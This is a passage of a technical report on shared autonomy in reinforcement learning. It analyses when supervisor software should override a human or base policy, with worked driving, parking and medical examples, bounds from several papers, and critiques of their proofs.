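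This gate lets the driver pull out when she decides to, because pulling out is rated 10 and following is rated 6. When she decides to follow, the software chooses the same action. In the overtaking lane, the gate replaces every attempt to drop back. The return is 8, which is 2 more than either party is guaranteed. It is 2 less than the best possible because nothing makes the driver pull out on the half of the trips when she decides to follow.

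Cheng and colleagues prefer a third version, which looks one step ahead and rates an action by its reward plus the average of M in the next state. This matters when the next state is uncertain. Suppose an action leads to a wet road or a dry one with equal probability. The driver would earn 10 on the wet road and 0 on the dry one, and the software the reverse. Each party's action value is 5, so generalised policy improvement rates the action at 5, below an alternative certain to earn 6. The one-step version rates it at 10, because whichever party does better on that road can take over once the road is known.

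None of these rules always beats the others. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the one-step lookahead earns 3/4 while comparing state values earns the optimal reward, but moving some of the rewards reverses their ranking. All the ratings assume that a single party will act for the rest of the task, although control may change hands again.

For the same reason, the rules can miss the best possible policy. Hussing and colleagues describe a task in which a good route requires one move left and then one move up. Each available policy moves in only one direction, either left, up or right. None can follow the route alone, so the route has zero value under each of them. The policy that goes right earns a tiny reward, which gives it the highest value at the start, so max-following goes right and earns almost nothing. The optimal policy earns nearly a point per step.

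### What it costs to learn both value functions

A supervisor that learns only its own values can protect only itself. Protecting both parties requires a second set of values, and both sets must be accurate in the same states because the rule compares them.

MAMBA, the learning method of Cheng and colleagues, starts each practice episode with the policy it is training. At a random moment, one of the existing policies takes over and finishes the episode, and the total reward from then on becomes a data point for estimating that policy's value function. If the existing policy were a human driver, she would have to take over the car in the middle of a manoeuvre she did not begin and finish the trip without help. The method has to estimate values for all the existing policies because it does not know in advance which one is best in which state.

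MAMBA was tested on four simulated control tasks with up to eight partly trained policies. Adding policies that were strictly weaker than the first still improved learning, which fits the theory, because a weaker policy may be better in some states. The benefit shrank in the more complex tasks. With a fixed amount of practice, each extra value function left less data for the others, and the estimates got worse. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that MAMBA needs a large amount of data and is not robust. A successor, MAPS, needs less data because it chooses more carefully which policy to try, but it is not robust either. The paper proposes an extended set of policies, so that learning can continue even if all the original ones are poor.

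Hussing and colleagues reduce the requirement in a different way. Their method, MaxIteration, needs accurate values only in the states that the mixed policy actually reaches, whereas the theorem of Barreto and colleagues asks for accuracy everywhere. It builds the mixed policy from the first step of the episode onwards:

1. Run the mixed policy built so far for h steps.
2. From the states it reaches, let each party finish the episode alone, and fit a value function to the results.
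3. At step h, give control to the party with the higher estimate, then move on to step h + 1.

With K policies and episodes of H steps, this takes on the order of HK fits, or about 200 for two parties and 100 steps. The learned policy's return is then at least that of the best single party, minus an error proportional to a chosen ε. However, the fits must be very accurate. For rewards between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of each fit must be on the order of ε³/(KH⁴). With ε = 1, two parties and 100 steps, that is one 200-millionth, or a typical error of 0.00007 points on returns of up to 100 (ignoring a constant factor that the theorem does not specify). Doubling the episode length makes the allowed squared error 16 times smaller.

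This is a worst-case requirement, and the method did well in simulation without coming close to meeting it. Hussing and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm, using policies trained on other tasks. In one example, the new task was to push a box, and the two existing policies could put the box in a bin and push a plate. They fitted the values with ordinary neural networks and updated the mixed policy only once every several steps. The mixed policy always did at least as well as the better of its two policies, and it sometimes completed a task that neither could complete. In other cases it earned a higher return without completing the task.

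Small estimation errors threaten the gains from handovers more than they threaten the guarantee. In another of their examples, two policies have nearly equal values at the start. Following the slightly better one leads to a state where a handover improves performance for the rest of the episode, while following the other never does. If an estimate reverses their ranking, the result is almost as good as the better party alone but loses nearly all the value that exact max-following would achieve.

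The method is feasible because it only has to match the better of the parties, not the optimum. Hussing and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn an optimal policy in certain large problems, even if it can fit value functions this well.

Barreto and colleagues show how to avoid relearning action values when the goal changes but the machine and its surroundings do not. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as time lost and fuel used. For each policy, they learn how much of each feature will accumulate after each action. When the weights change, multiplying these totals by the new weights and adding the results gives the policy's new action values. This works only if the policy acts the same way after the change. A driver who is now in a hurry will probably drive differently, so the totals learned from her earlier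 driving will no longer apply.

### Interventional assistance

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, try to protect both parties with one set of values that belongs to neither of them. The base policy is a human pilot who knows the goal, such as where to land a spacecraft. The supervisor is a copilot program that does not know it. A third policy, an expert program, trains with the goal in view, and its action values Q^e serve as the judge. The copilot's action replaces the pilot's only if the expert's values prefer it for every possible goal g:

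$$Q^{e}(s,a_{\text{sup}} \mid g) > Q^{e}(s,a_{\text{base}} \mid g)\quad\text{for all } g.$$

The program does not override the pilot if even one possible goal favours the pilot's action. When the possible goals form a continuous range, the program checks a sample of 1,000.

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the mixed policy's return is at least the pilot's when she is near-optimal, and at least the copilot's when she performs badly. Near-optimal means that her actions score about as high as the best available under the expert's values, and performing badly means that they score about as low as the worst available. The theorem does not cover pilots in between, who are probably the majority.

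Behind these claims are two bounds that apply to any pilot:

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{base}}) - \beta R\Big[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big]^2 D,$$

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) - (1-\beta) R\Big[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big]^2 D.$$

R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards on one step. β is Xue and colleagues' measure of the override rate, weighted by disagreement. D is the average disagreement between the two parties' action probabilities, on the scale from 0 to 2.

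With γ = 0.99, R = 1, β = 0.05 and D = 1, the squared term is 99² = 9,801, so the first bound allows a loss of about 490 points against the pilot. Any two policies in this setting can differ in return by at most R/(1−γ) = 100 points, so the bound adds no information. It becomes informative when β falls below about 1%, and it limits the loss to 1 point only when β is about 0.01%.

Like the earlier bounds based on disagreement, this one counts all the remaining return as lost at each override, so it counts the same points several times. With 5 overrides (5% of 100 discounted steps) at 100 points each, the total is 500 points. The calculation doesn't use the expert's values, so it would apply equally to a copilot that overrode at random.

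It is also safer than the printed bound, which can fail. The proof assumes that the gate depends only on the state, but the gate compares individual actions. Suppose there is only one goal, and both parties choose at random between a short road and a long one. The expert would earn 10 on the short road, the pilot and the copilot would each earn 0 there, and anyone would earn 6 on the long road. Alone, each party averages 3. When the pilot chooses the long road and the copilot proposes the short one, the gate switches to the short one, so the car takes the short road on three quarters of trips and the average falls to 1.5. The two parties' action probabilities are identical, so D = 0 and the printed bounds allow no loss. Using the plain share of steps with an override, as in the calculation that gave 500, fixes the first bound.

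### A near-optimal pilot

McMahan and colleagues derive the claim about near-optimal pilots from the first bound by arguing that the copilot's action will not score higher under the expert's values than one that is already about the best. Overrides therefore become rare, so β and the permitted loss both approach 0. But at β = 0 the pilot chooses every action that matters, and any override rule that never changes her actions "does at least as well as the pilot."

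If the pilot is only nearly optimal, some overrides can remain, and the claim can fail. Suppose the expert would earn 10 on the short road and 9.9 on the long road. Alone, the pilot takes the long road and earns 9.9. On the short road, either she or the copilot would lose 0.1 per step for 50 steps. The expert's values rate the short road higher, so the copilot overrides her at the fork. After that, its actions are no better than hers, and it does not override again. The return is 10 − 5 = 5, even though the expert's values never rate the pilot's actions more than 0.1 below the best.

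### "Not every goal" is not "no goal"

The claim about a badly performing pilot has a more basic problem. It relies on Lemma 4, whose proof contains an invalid step. The lemma states that, under the expert's values, the mixed policy's action is on average at least as good as the copilot's. This holds when an override takes place, because the two actions are then the same. When there is no override, the copilot's action was no better for at least one goal. The proof concludes that it was no better for any goal, which does not follow.

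Suppose a driver wants the north exit but misreads a sign and steers south, while the copilot would steer north.

| Action | Expert's value if the goal is north | Expert's value if the goal is south |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot steers north | 10 | 0 |
| Driver steers south | 0 | 10 |

The copilot's action is better for the driver's actual goal but worse for the other one, so the gate leaves her in control. The car goes south and earns 0, while the copilot alone would have earned 10. This contradicts the lemma. It also contradicts the second claim of Theorem 1, because the driver took the worst possible action for her goal and the mixed policy still did worse than the copilot.

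The lemma holds if there is only one possible goal, since "not better for every goal" and "no better for any goal" then mean the same thing. A narrower version of the second claim also holds if the pilot's action is the worst for every goal and the copilot's is strictly better for every goal. The copilot then overrides at every step, so the mixed policy equals the copilot. Similarly, the mixed policy equals a perfect pilot when there are no overrides.

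The proof of the second bound also uses the lemma, but a bound of that size can be proved without it. The calculation with 100 points per override works here too if the steps without an override replace the steps with one. That calculation cannot be used to show that a bad pilot will be overridden often, and the driver who misread the sign is a counterexample.

The version that McMahan and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, has the same lemma, theorems and proofs, so the gap in the argument remains.

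Requiring agreement across all goals could still ensure that shared control does at least as well as the pilot alone if the gate used her own action values for each goal instead of the expert's. Her real goal is among those the gate checks, so every override would have a value at least as high as her own action, assuming she controlled all later steps, and the policy improvement theorem would apply. The same requirement cannot ensure that shared control does at least as well as the copilot alone, because the pilot stays in control whenever her action has the higher value for any one goal, even when the copilot is right.

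## How does the probability of an override change the result?

The effect of the override probability depends on which values the supervisor uses to compare actions. If it uses the base policy's exact values, the expected return is never lower than the base policy's alone, whatever the override probability. If it uses its own values, overriding only some of the time can produce a lower expected return than either the base policy or the supervisor would achieve alone.

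The probability of an override is often between 0 and 1, because a driver may hold the wheel against the software, a radio link may lose a command, or a designer may limit how often the software intervenes.

### More overrides can earn less

Suppose a driver looking for a parking space passes a distant car park and then a central one. Without the software, she misses both entrances and gets a return of 0. At each entrance, the software takes over with the same probability φ and parks the car. A space in the distant car park is worth 1 and ends the trip, and a space in the central one is worth 10.

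The driver's own state value is 0 at both entrances, so an override has an advantage of 1 at the distant car park and 10 at the central one. The car always reaches the distant car park, but it reaches the central one only with probability 1−φ. By the performance difference lemma, the gain is the sum of φ times the advantage over the states the car visits:

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}) = \varphi\cdot 1 + (1-\varphi)\,\varphi\cdot 10 = 11\varphi - 10\varphi^2.$$

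Neither term in the sum can be negative, so no φ gives a lower return than the driver alone. But the return rises to 3.025 at φ = 0.55 and then falls to 1 at φ = 1. Overriding at every entrance gives no higher return than overriding with probability 0.1, because the car always enters the distant car park and never reaches the better one. With a separate probability for each entrance, the software could leave the driver alone at the first and always override at the second, for a return of 10.

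As in the lorry example, the driver's values make this option look worse than it is because they leave out the help she would get later. Recomputing the values after a first round of overrides corrects this. If φ was 1 in that round, the mixed policy earns 1 from the distant entrance and 10 from the central one, so driving past the distant car park now has an advantage of 10 − 1 = +9. In the second round the software drives past, and the return rises to 10. By the policy improvement theorem, no round can lower the return as long as the values are exact each time.

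Recomputing the values requires data from trips with overrides. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, collect such data while a learning program shares a machine with an existing controller. At every step, one value function rates the actions both propose, and the machine carries out the higher-rated one. They train the value function on that action, whichever party proposed it. This doesn't entirely settle how to value the steps that follow, because the learning method they build on normally assumes that the learning program will choose the next action.

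### Missed overrides

Now suppose the supervisor uses its own values. At a fork, the driver would take the safe road, which is worth 6. The software would take the mountain road, which is worth 10 if the software also drives the hairpin bends and 3 if the driver does. The software takes over with probability φ at the fork and again, independently, at the bends.

By the software's values the mountain road is worth 10 and the safe road 6, so it flags the driver's choice. If it replaces every flagged action, the return is 10. Otherwise the return is

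$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = (1-\varphi)\cdot 6 + \varphi\,\big[\varphi\cdot 10 + (1-\varphi)\cdot 3\big] = 6 - 3\varphi + 7\varphi^2.$$

This is below the driver's 6 for every φ between 0 and 3/7. The minimum is about 5.68, at φ = 3/14, where the software often starts the mountain road but seldom finishes it.

The lemma, applied with the software's values, shows what each missed override costs. At the fork, the driver's choice has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4. At the bends, which the car reaches with probability φ, her driving has an advantage of 3 − 10 = −7. Each loss occurs only when the override fails to happen, so

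$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) = -(1-\varphi)\cdot 4 - \varphi(1-\varphi)\cdot 7.$$

At φ = 0.95 the loss is about 0.53 points. More generally, if the supervisor replaces flagged actions with probability at least φ and no flagged state has a predicted loss above L, the mixed policy's return is at least

$$J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) - \frac{(1-\varphi)\,L}{1-\gamma}.$$

States without a flag add no negative terms to the sum. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, missing 5% of overrides can lower performance by up to 5 points.

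The driver's values explain why overrides lower performance when their probability is small. If she continues after an override, its advantage is 3 − 6 = −3 at the fork and 10 − 3 = +7 at the bends. The gain at the bends requires both overrides, which occur together with probability φ². When φ is small, φ² is far smaller, so the net effect is almost entirely the loss at the fork.

In both examples, a new random draw at every step decides who drives. If a single draw decided this for the whole trip, the expected return would be a weighted average of the two parties' returns, so it could not fall below the lower of them. On the mountain road it would be 6 + 4φ, which is never below the driver's 6. In the parking example it would be φ, which is less than step-by-step overrides earn at any φ between 0 and 1. Predicting the return therefore requires knowing whether missed overrides cluster on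 the same trips, as well as the override rate over many trips, even if that rate is the same in every state.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford deliberately use a small mixing probability. Their method, conservative policy iteration, replaces a policy with a mixture of itself and a second policy that often, but not always, chooses better actions. The mixing probability is the same in every state. After each update, the method searches again for a better second policy to combine with the new mixture.

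They measure the second policy by its policy advantage. In this report's terms, it is the average advantage of the supervisor's action over the states that the base policy visits when it acts alone:

$$\mathbb{A} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{base}}}\big[A^{\text{base}}(s,\text{sup})\big].$$

Unassisted trips are enough to estimate this. The exact gain, however, depends on the states visited with overrides in place. The theorem charges a penalty for the difference:

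$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\varphi}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\varphi\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma(1-\varphi)}\right),$$

where κ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the supervisor's action has in any state.

The penalty depends on the probability that a trip has had no override by step t, which is (1−φ)^t. On such trips, the car is where the driver alone would have taken it. On the others, it could be anywhere, so the supervisor's average advantage may be as low as −κ where the unassisted average was as high as κ. The error on these trips, which occur with probability 1 − (1−φ)^t, is therefore at most 2κ. Multiplying this bound by that probability and by φ, then adding up the discounted steps, gives the theorem.

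For small φ, the gain grows in proportion to φ and the penalty in proportion to φ². In the parking example, the gain is 11φ and the penalty is 10φ². The 11 is the sum of the advantages at the two entrances, both of which the driver passes when driving alone. The penalty is the return lost because overrides at the first entrance keep the car from reaching the second.

A positive policy advantage is therefore enough for some small φ to improve the return, even if the supervisor is wrong in some states. Suppose the distant car park charges a fee, so that parking there is worth −1. The rule based on the driver's values would forbid that override. With the same φ at both entrances, the return is now 9φ − 10φ², which is above the driver's 0 for every φ between 0 and 0.9 and falls to −1 at φ = 1. On the mountain road no small φ can help, because the driver alone never reaches the bends and the policy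 advantage over the states she visits includes only the loss of 3 at the fork.

*Safe Policy Iteration* explains that small steps help because similar policies visit similar states, so one policy's action values predict the other's performance well. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) applies the same guarantee to a policy learned from a fixed set of recordings. Its method takes only one restrained step away from the recorded behaviour. Recomputing the values without new trips would require many steps from the same recordings, and the paper's authors knew of no similar guarantee for methods that do this.

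The mixing probabilities that guarantee a gain are tiny. Kakade and Langford recommend one that depends only on 𝔸, the discount factor and the largest reward. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards run from 0 to 1 and the policy advantage is 1 point. Converted to these units, their formula gives φ = 0.000025, or one step in 40,000, and guarantees a gain of about 0.001 points on returns of up to 100. If κ is also known, and is 2 points, the full theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.07 points at φ = 0.15%, but no gain when φ is above about 0.34%. Kakade and Langford also report a two-state example, which they don't print, in which the bound is exact. A better general bound would therefore need more information about the task.

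Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that widely used learning methods such as TRPO and PPO derive from conservative policy iteration, but that its guarantee often fails with the approximate values these methods use. Their own version keeps its value estimates from exceeding the true values, then chooses the mixing probability that maximises a lower bound on the gain. In their simulated robot tasks, which used an approximation of the method, the estimates were often, but not always, below the measured returns.

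### Advice that people follow only some of the time

The designer sets φ in conservative policy iteration, but when software only gives advice, φ depends on the person who receives it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models this with the mixed-policy formula and a constant φ, called the adherence level. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability φ and otherwise does what she has always done. Adherence can be low. In a field experiment the paper cites, merchants rejected a data-driven tool's recommendations 71% of the time.

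Their worst case resembles the mountain road. It has five states, and they suggest reading one of them as a newly introduced treatment. A doctor's usual practice earns 1 point per period from the third period on. The new treatment earns an extra 0.1 points in the second period and then the same 1 point per period, if the doctor follows it up as recommended. If she instead uses her habitual follow-up, which suits her usual practice, she loses 1 point in every later period.

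With a discount factor of 0.5, the return is 0.5 under usual practice and 0.55 under the new treatment if it is followed through. If the software recommends the new treatment and the doctor adheres with probability φ, the return is 0.5 + φ(φ − 0.95). It falls to about 0.27 when she follows a little under half the recommendations. Even when she follows nine in ten, the return is 0.455, which is lower than the 0.5 she would get without advice.

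Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, some task makes this loss as large as one likes. They measure the loss in points, not as a share of the return, and increase it by letting the discount factor γ approach 1. When the doctor follows nine recommendations in ten, she loses about 18 points with γ = 0.99 and about 180 with γ = 0.999. But her return from usual practice also grows, from 98 to 998, so in this example the loss stays at about 18% of that return.

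Partial adherence can also help. In a variant, the doctor's habitual follow-up is better than the recommended one, but she would never start the new treatment on her own. Following half the recommendations then earns 0.775, more than following all or none of them.

The remedy is to choose the advice with the adherence level already in the calculation. Recommending action a becomes a gamble that produces a with probability φ and the person's usual action otherwise:

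$$v(s) = \max_a \big\{\varphi\, Q_v(s,a) + (1-\varphi)\,Q_v(s,\text{base})\big\}.$$

Here Q_v(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of v in the next state. This is an ordinary planning problem with altered actions, so standard methods solve it. The solution v is the value of the mixed policy, so it accounts for the person's later lapses and the later advice.

For the doctor, the software should recommend the new treatment only if φ is above 0.95. (The threshold printed in the paper works out at 0.9, where its own formula for the return still gives less than usual practice.) The same calculation corrects both of the driving examples:

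| φ | Parking, fixed rule | Parking, adjusted to φ | Mountain road, fixed rule | Mountain road, adjusted to φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 5.77 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 5.68 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 8 | 8.08 | 8.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The returns in the adjusted columns never fall as φ rises, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this holds for every task. If a person follows advice more often, the software can still reproduce the behaviour at a lower φ by sometimes recommending what she would have done anyway, so the best possible return cannot drop. At φ = 0 that is the return she gets on her own, so the adjusted advice never does worse than no advice.

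How much the adjustment matters depends on the person's habits. In a simulated machine-maintenance task, advice that assumed perfect adherence earned up to 13.34% less than adjusted advice when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. The largest shortfall was about 4% when the operator would at least repair a broken machine. In a simulated drug-dosing task, the largest shortfall was 6.52% if the habit was always to give a low dose, under 1% for a medium dose and close to zero for a high dose. The best policy also prescribes a high dose for the sickest patients. These figures compare the two kinds of advice with each other, not with the person acting alone.

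Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when the adherence level is uncertain, planning for the lowest plausible level gives the best worst-case result. However, this plan can perform much worse than the best one if adherence is higher than assumed. In the parking example, software that plans for φ = 0.05 will recommend the distant car park, and a driver who follows every recommendation will then earn 1 instead of 10.

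φ is also hard to estimate from experience, because when advice and habit agree on a step, the person's action doesn't show whether she was following the advice. Her adherence may also change with the advice she gets, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect a model of that feedback to be intractable for long tasks. Their equivalence between random adherence and a constant φ assumes that adherence is drawn independently at each step. They leave open the case in which a person randomly chooses once whether to follow or ignore the software for the whole task.

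### Limits on the number of overrides

A designer can also cap overrides directly. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) give a copilot program a fixed number of overrides per episode. The copilot's input includes the pilot's intended action and the number of overrides left. Once none are left, all the pilot's actions go through, and the copilot's training reward drops each time it tries to intervene.

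The number left has to be part of the state because it changes what an override is worth. With exact values and a gate that depends on the state alone, the best use of b remaining overrides satisfies

$$V_b(s) = \max\big\{Q_b(s,\text{base}),\; \max_a Q_{b-1}(s,a)\big\}, \qquad V_0 = V^{\text{base}}.$$

Q_b(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V_b in the next state. The supervisor overrides now or saves the override for later, depending on which term is larger. In the parking example with one override, using it at the distant car park yields 1 and saving it yields 10. A second override would add nothing, and the best rule would leave it unused.

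A rule that uses all the overrides it is allowed can do much worse. Narayanan and colleagues limit the average share of steps with an override. Their approximation weights states by how often the human visits them unassisted, and it overrides where the gain under the human's values is largest. If the limit is half of all steps, this method picks the central car park and earns 10, but if the limit is every step, it adds the distant one and earns 1. They call the approximation reasonable when overrides are rare. Consistent with this, using the human's values in their chess simulations no longer works better than using the engine's at high override rates.

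Tan and colleagues also tried a softer limit, subtracting a penalty λ from the copilot's reward at each override. The penalty works like the margin in Xue and colleagues' rule, except that the copilot trains with the pilot in the loop, so the copilot's values reflect the pilot's later actions and its own later overrides.

The right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, so a third version adjusts the penalty automatically to bring the override rate towards a target. With a target of 10%, each override raises the penalty by nine times as much as each step without an override lowers it, so the changes cancel out when one step in ten has an override.

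They tested all three with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and with a pilot prone to random mistakes in *Super Mario Bros.*, and compared them with the tolerance rule of Reddy and colleagues. The fixed penalty generally needed the fewest overrides to reach a given return. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best return while overriding 21% of steps.

Fixing the number of overrides worked about as well as the tolerance rule with three of the four Lunar Lander pilots, but extremely badly with the fourth, which repeated its previous action 80% of the time. That pilot took far longer to finish an episode, so the same number of overrides covered a much smaller share of it. The self-adjusting penalty tended to produce frequent overrides even with targets of 0, 10% or 20%, because the copilot still intervened whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. It suits a pilot who wants help without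 tuning a penalty, but not one who wants hardly any overrides.

### When to spend a single override

With only one override, the best action is the one with the highest value under the base policy. Narayanan and colleagues note that the timing would be simple if the supervisor could see the whole unassisted trip in advance, because it would step in where the gain is largest. In practice, it has to decide at each state whether to override now or wait for a better opportunity that may never come, which is called an optimal stopping problem.

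Suppose a trip has three occasions for an override. The gain on each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points, independently of the others, and the software learns it only when the occasion arrives. The solution works backwards:

1. On the last occasion, waiting is worth nothing, so the software takes any gain. The average is 5.
2. On the second, it should act only if the gain is above 5. Half the time it does, for an average of 7.5, and otherwise it waits and gets 5 on average. Together that makes 6.25.
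3. On the first, it should act only if the gain is above 6.25. The expected gain over the whole trip is then about 6.95.

Always acting on the first occasion would gain 5 on average, and acting with perfect foresight would gain 7.5. The threshold falls as the trip goes on, so a fixed margin would be too low early on or too high later.

Choosing when to override in a real task requires knowing the base policy's values in the current state and forecasting which states it will reach and how large the later gains will be. Narayanan and colleagues' single-override simulations intervene at randomly drawn chess positions, so they compare methods for choosing the move but don't test methods for choosing when to intervene.

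## What happens when value estimates are wrong or the supervisor lacks information?

If every value estimate is within e points of the truth, a rule that compares actions by the base policy's values keeps its guarantee with a margin of 2e. Missing information is a different problem, because a supervisor's estimates can be exactly right on average, given what it observes, and still lead it to override a person who knows more.

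### A margin of twice the error

As in the bound of Barreto and colleagues, one estimate can be e too high while the other is e too low, so for any override

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} - 2e.$$

With a margin of 2e, every override that passes has a true gain of zero or more, and the policy improvement theorem applies as before. Without a margin, each override can lose up to 2e, while steps without an override lose nothing, so

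$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{base}}) - \frac{2e\,b}{1-\gamma},$$

where b is again the plain discounted share of steps with an override. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.1 and overrides on 5% of steps, the loss is at most 1 point.

The margin also blocks some overrides that would improve performance. For example, a margin of 0.2 blocks an override with a true gain of 0.3 if its estimated gain is only 0.1. Only overrides with a true gain of at least 4e are certain to pass.

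If the rule uses the supervisor's values and the supervisor's return is the yardstick, the margin has to go the other way. The danger is then in the steps without an override, where the true loss can exceed the margin ε by 2e:

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) - \frac{(1-b)(\varepsilon + 2e)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The full guarantee holds again only at ε = −2e, so the supervisor acts unless the base policy's choice looks better by at least 2e. The theorem of Xue and colleagues assumes exact values. At their settings, it allows a loss of up to 114 points relative to the teacher, and an error of 0.5 in each value estimate would raise that limit to 209.

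In practice nobody knows e. A learned value function tends to be accurate in states that resemble its training data and can be far off elsewhere. McMahan and colleagues found that their expert's value estimates were poor in unfamiliar states unless its training episodes started from randomised states, and that the poor estimates limited how much the copilot could help.

### Random errors and the best-looking action

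Suppose the supervisor's action is truly 1 point worse than the base policy's, and the estimate of each action's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2. The supervisor overrides wrongly if this error exceeds 1, which happens about 24% of the time. With a margin of 1, the error must exceed 2, and the probability falls to about 8%. No margin reduces it to zero, because normal errors have no upper limit.

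The same margin also blocks some good overrides. If the supervisor's action is truly better by 1, a margin of 1 lowers the override rate from 76% to 50%.

These percentages are shares of states, not visits. A trained network gives the same estimate each time the car returns to a state, so the supervisor makes the wrong override on every visit to about a quarter of such states and never makes it in the others.

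Wrong overrides become more likely when the supervisor has several actions to choose from. Suppose there are ten alternatives, each truly worse than the base policy's action by 1, with the same independent errors. The largest of the ten errors averages about 1.54, so the best-looking alternative appears, on average, about 0.54 points better than the base policy's action. The probability of a wrong override rises from 24% to about 68%, and requiring a margin of 1 lowers it only to about 34%.

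None of the ten estimates is biased on its own. The bias comes from picking the highest one, because an action is more likely to come out on top when its error happens to be large and positive. With a hundred candidates, the winner would appear about 1.5 points better. (A margin of 2e is safe for any number of candidates, but only because it assumes that no estimate at all is off by more than e.)

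Any rule that searches for the highest-rated action, including the one Narayanan and colleagues use in chess, tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. A supervisor with a limited number of overrides faces this problem again when it chooses which states to use them in, because it saves them for the largest estimated gains, which are also the most likely to be overestimates.

One remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and rate it with a second set from separate data. The second set's errors did not affect the choice, so the chosen action again appears worse by 1 on average. Splitting a fixed amount of data in half makes each error about 1.4 times as large, which puts the probability of a wrong override at about 31%, still less than half of 68%.

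### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

An ensemble is a group of networks that each learn the same values. Xue and colleagues use ten, with the same design but different random starting weights, and average their ratings. If the ten errors were independent, averaging would cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.32, and the 24% in the single-action example would drop to about 1.3%. But the networks all train on the same data, so they probably share many errors. If the correlation between any two networks' errors is 0.5, the 24% drops only to about 17%.

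When Xue and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered, the ensemble turned out to be important for performance.

Their second trigger hands control to the teacher when the networks disagree, meaning that the variance of their ten ratings of the student's choice exceeds 2.5. High variance suggests that the state is unlike those in the networks' training data. The supervisor therefore takes over where its estimates are least tested, and perhaps where its driving is too. Suppose a driver turns onto a gravel track that the software has never seen, where she would earn 8 points and the software would earn 3. The networks disagree, so the software takes over and the car earns 3. The guarantee relative to the supervisor still holds, but the car earns 5 points less than it would have with the driver in control.

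Changing the variance threshold made little difference to performance in the tests. The student was a program still learning to drive, so the teacher was often the safer choice in unfamiliar situations. When the base policy is a skilled human, it makes more sense to leave the human in control by default in those situations.

A pessimistic rule keeps the base policy's action by default. It overrides only if a low estimate for the supervisor's action is still larger than a high estimate for the base policy's. The supervisor's action must therefore lead by a margin that varies from state to state, depending on how uncertain the estimates are. Suppose each value is the average result of recorded trips, and single trips vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is 1 point after 100 trips and 0.1 after 10,000. If the rule allows two standard errors on each side, the margin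 is 4 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

The asymmetry is essential because lowering both estimates by the same amount leaves the comparison unchanged. The error bars must also be accurate. If ten networks learn the same mistake from the same data, their estimates will vary little, and the resulting margin will be too small to guard against that mistake.

### Testing a rule on recorded trips

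Safe policy improvement methods use recordings of an existing policy to find a new one that is, with high probability, at least as good. One approach tests an override rule as a whole instead of trusting each value estimate.

In the lorry example, recordings of the driver alone are enough to test the rule "always complete the pass once in the overtaking lane". She completes a quarter of the passes she begins, and the rule would make completion certain. Trips on which she completed the pass therefore count four times, trips on which she began to pass the lorry but dropped back count zero times, and trips on which she stayed behind it count once. Completed passes are an eighth of all trips, so the weighted average is ½ × 6 + ⅛ × 4 × 10 = 8, which is the correct return for the rule.

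The estimated gain is 3 points per trip, with a standard deviation of about 10. By a normal approximation, a typical sample needs about 32 trips for the lower 95% confidence limit to be above zero. A designer who adopts the rule only after it passes this test limits the risk of adopting a rule that brings no gain to about 5%.

This is impractical for long tasks. If a rule needed ten such overrides in a row, only one recorded trip in a million would contain the right sequence, and that trip would need a weight of a million. Testing many rules also brings back the selection effect. If twenty useless rules each have a 5% chance of passing an independent test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

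Another approach, baseline bootstrapping, counts how often each action was recorded in each state. Where the count is too low, the new policy keeps the base policy's probability for that action, so overrides happen only where data are plentiful. This relies on the counts being a good guide to accuracy, which is easiest to check when the task has relatively few distinct states.

Both approaches also require the recordings to contain the information the driver based her choices on. Suppose she completes a pass only when she can see that the lane ahead is clear, and the recordings don't show whether it is. Her completed passes then have good results because the lane was clear. Software that completed every pass would also do so in situations where she would have dropped back, and the true return could be far below 8.

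### What the supervisor cannot see

A delivery driver at a junction knows whether her customer is at the farm or the mill. Driving to the right place earns 10, driving to the wrong one loses 2, and waiting at the junction for a phone call earns 5. The software doesn't have the address and assigns equal probability to both places.

The driver turns towards the farm. The software estimates the return from turning at ½ × 10 + ½ × (−2) = 4 and the return from waiting at 5, so it stops the car. Stopping lowers the actual return from 10 to 5.

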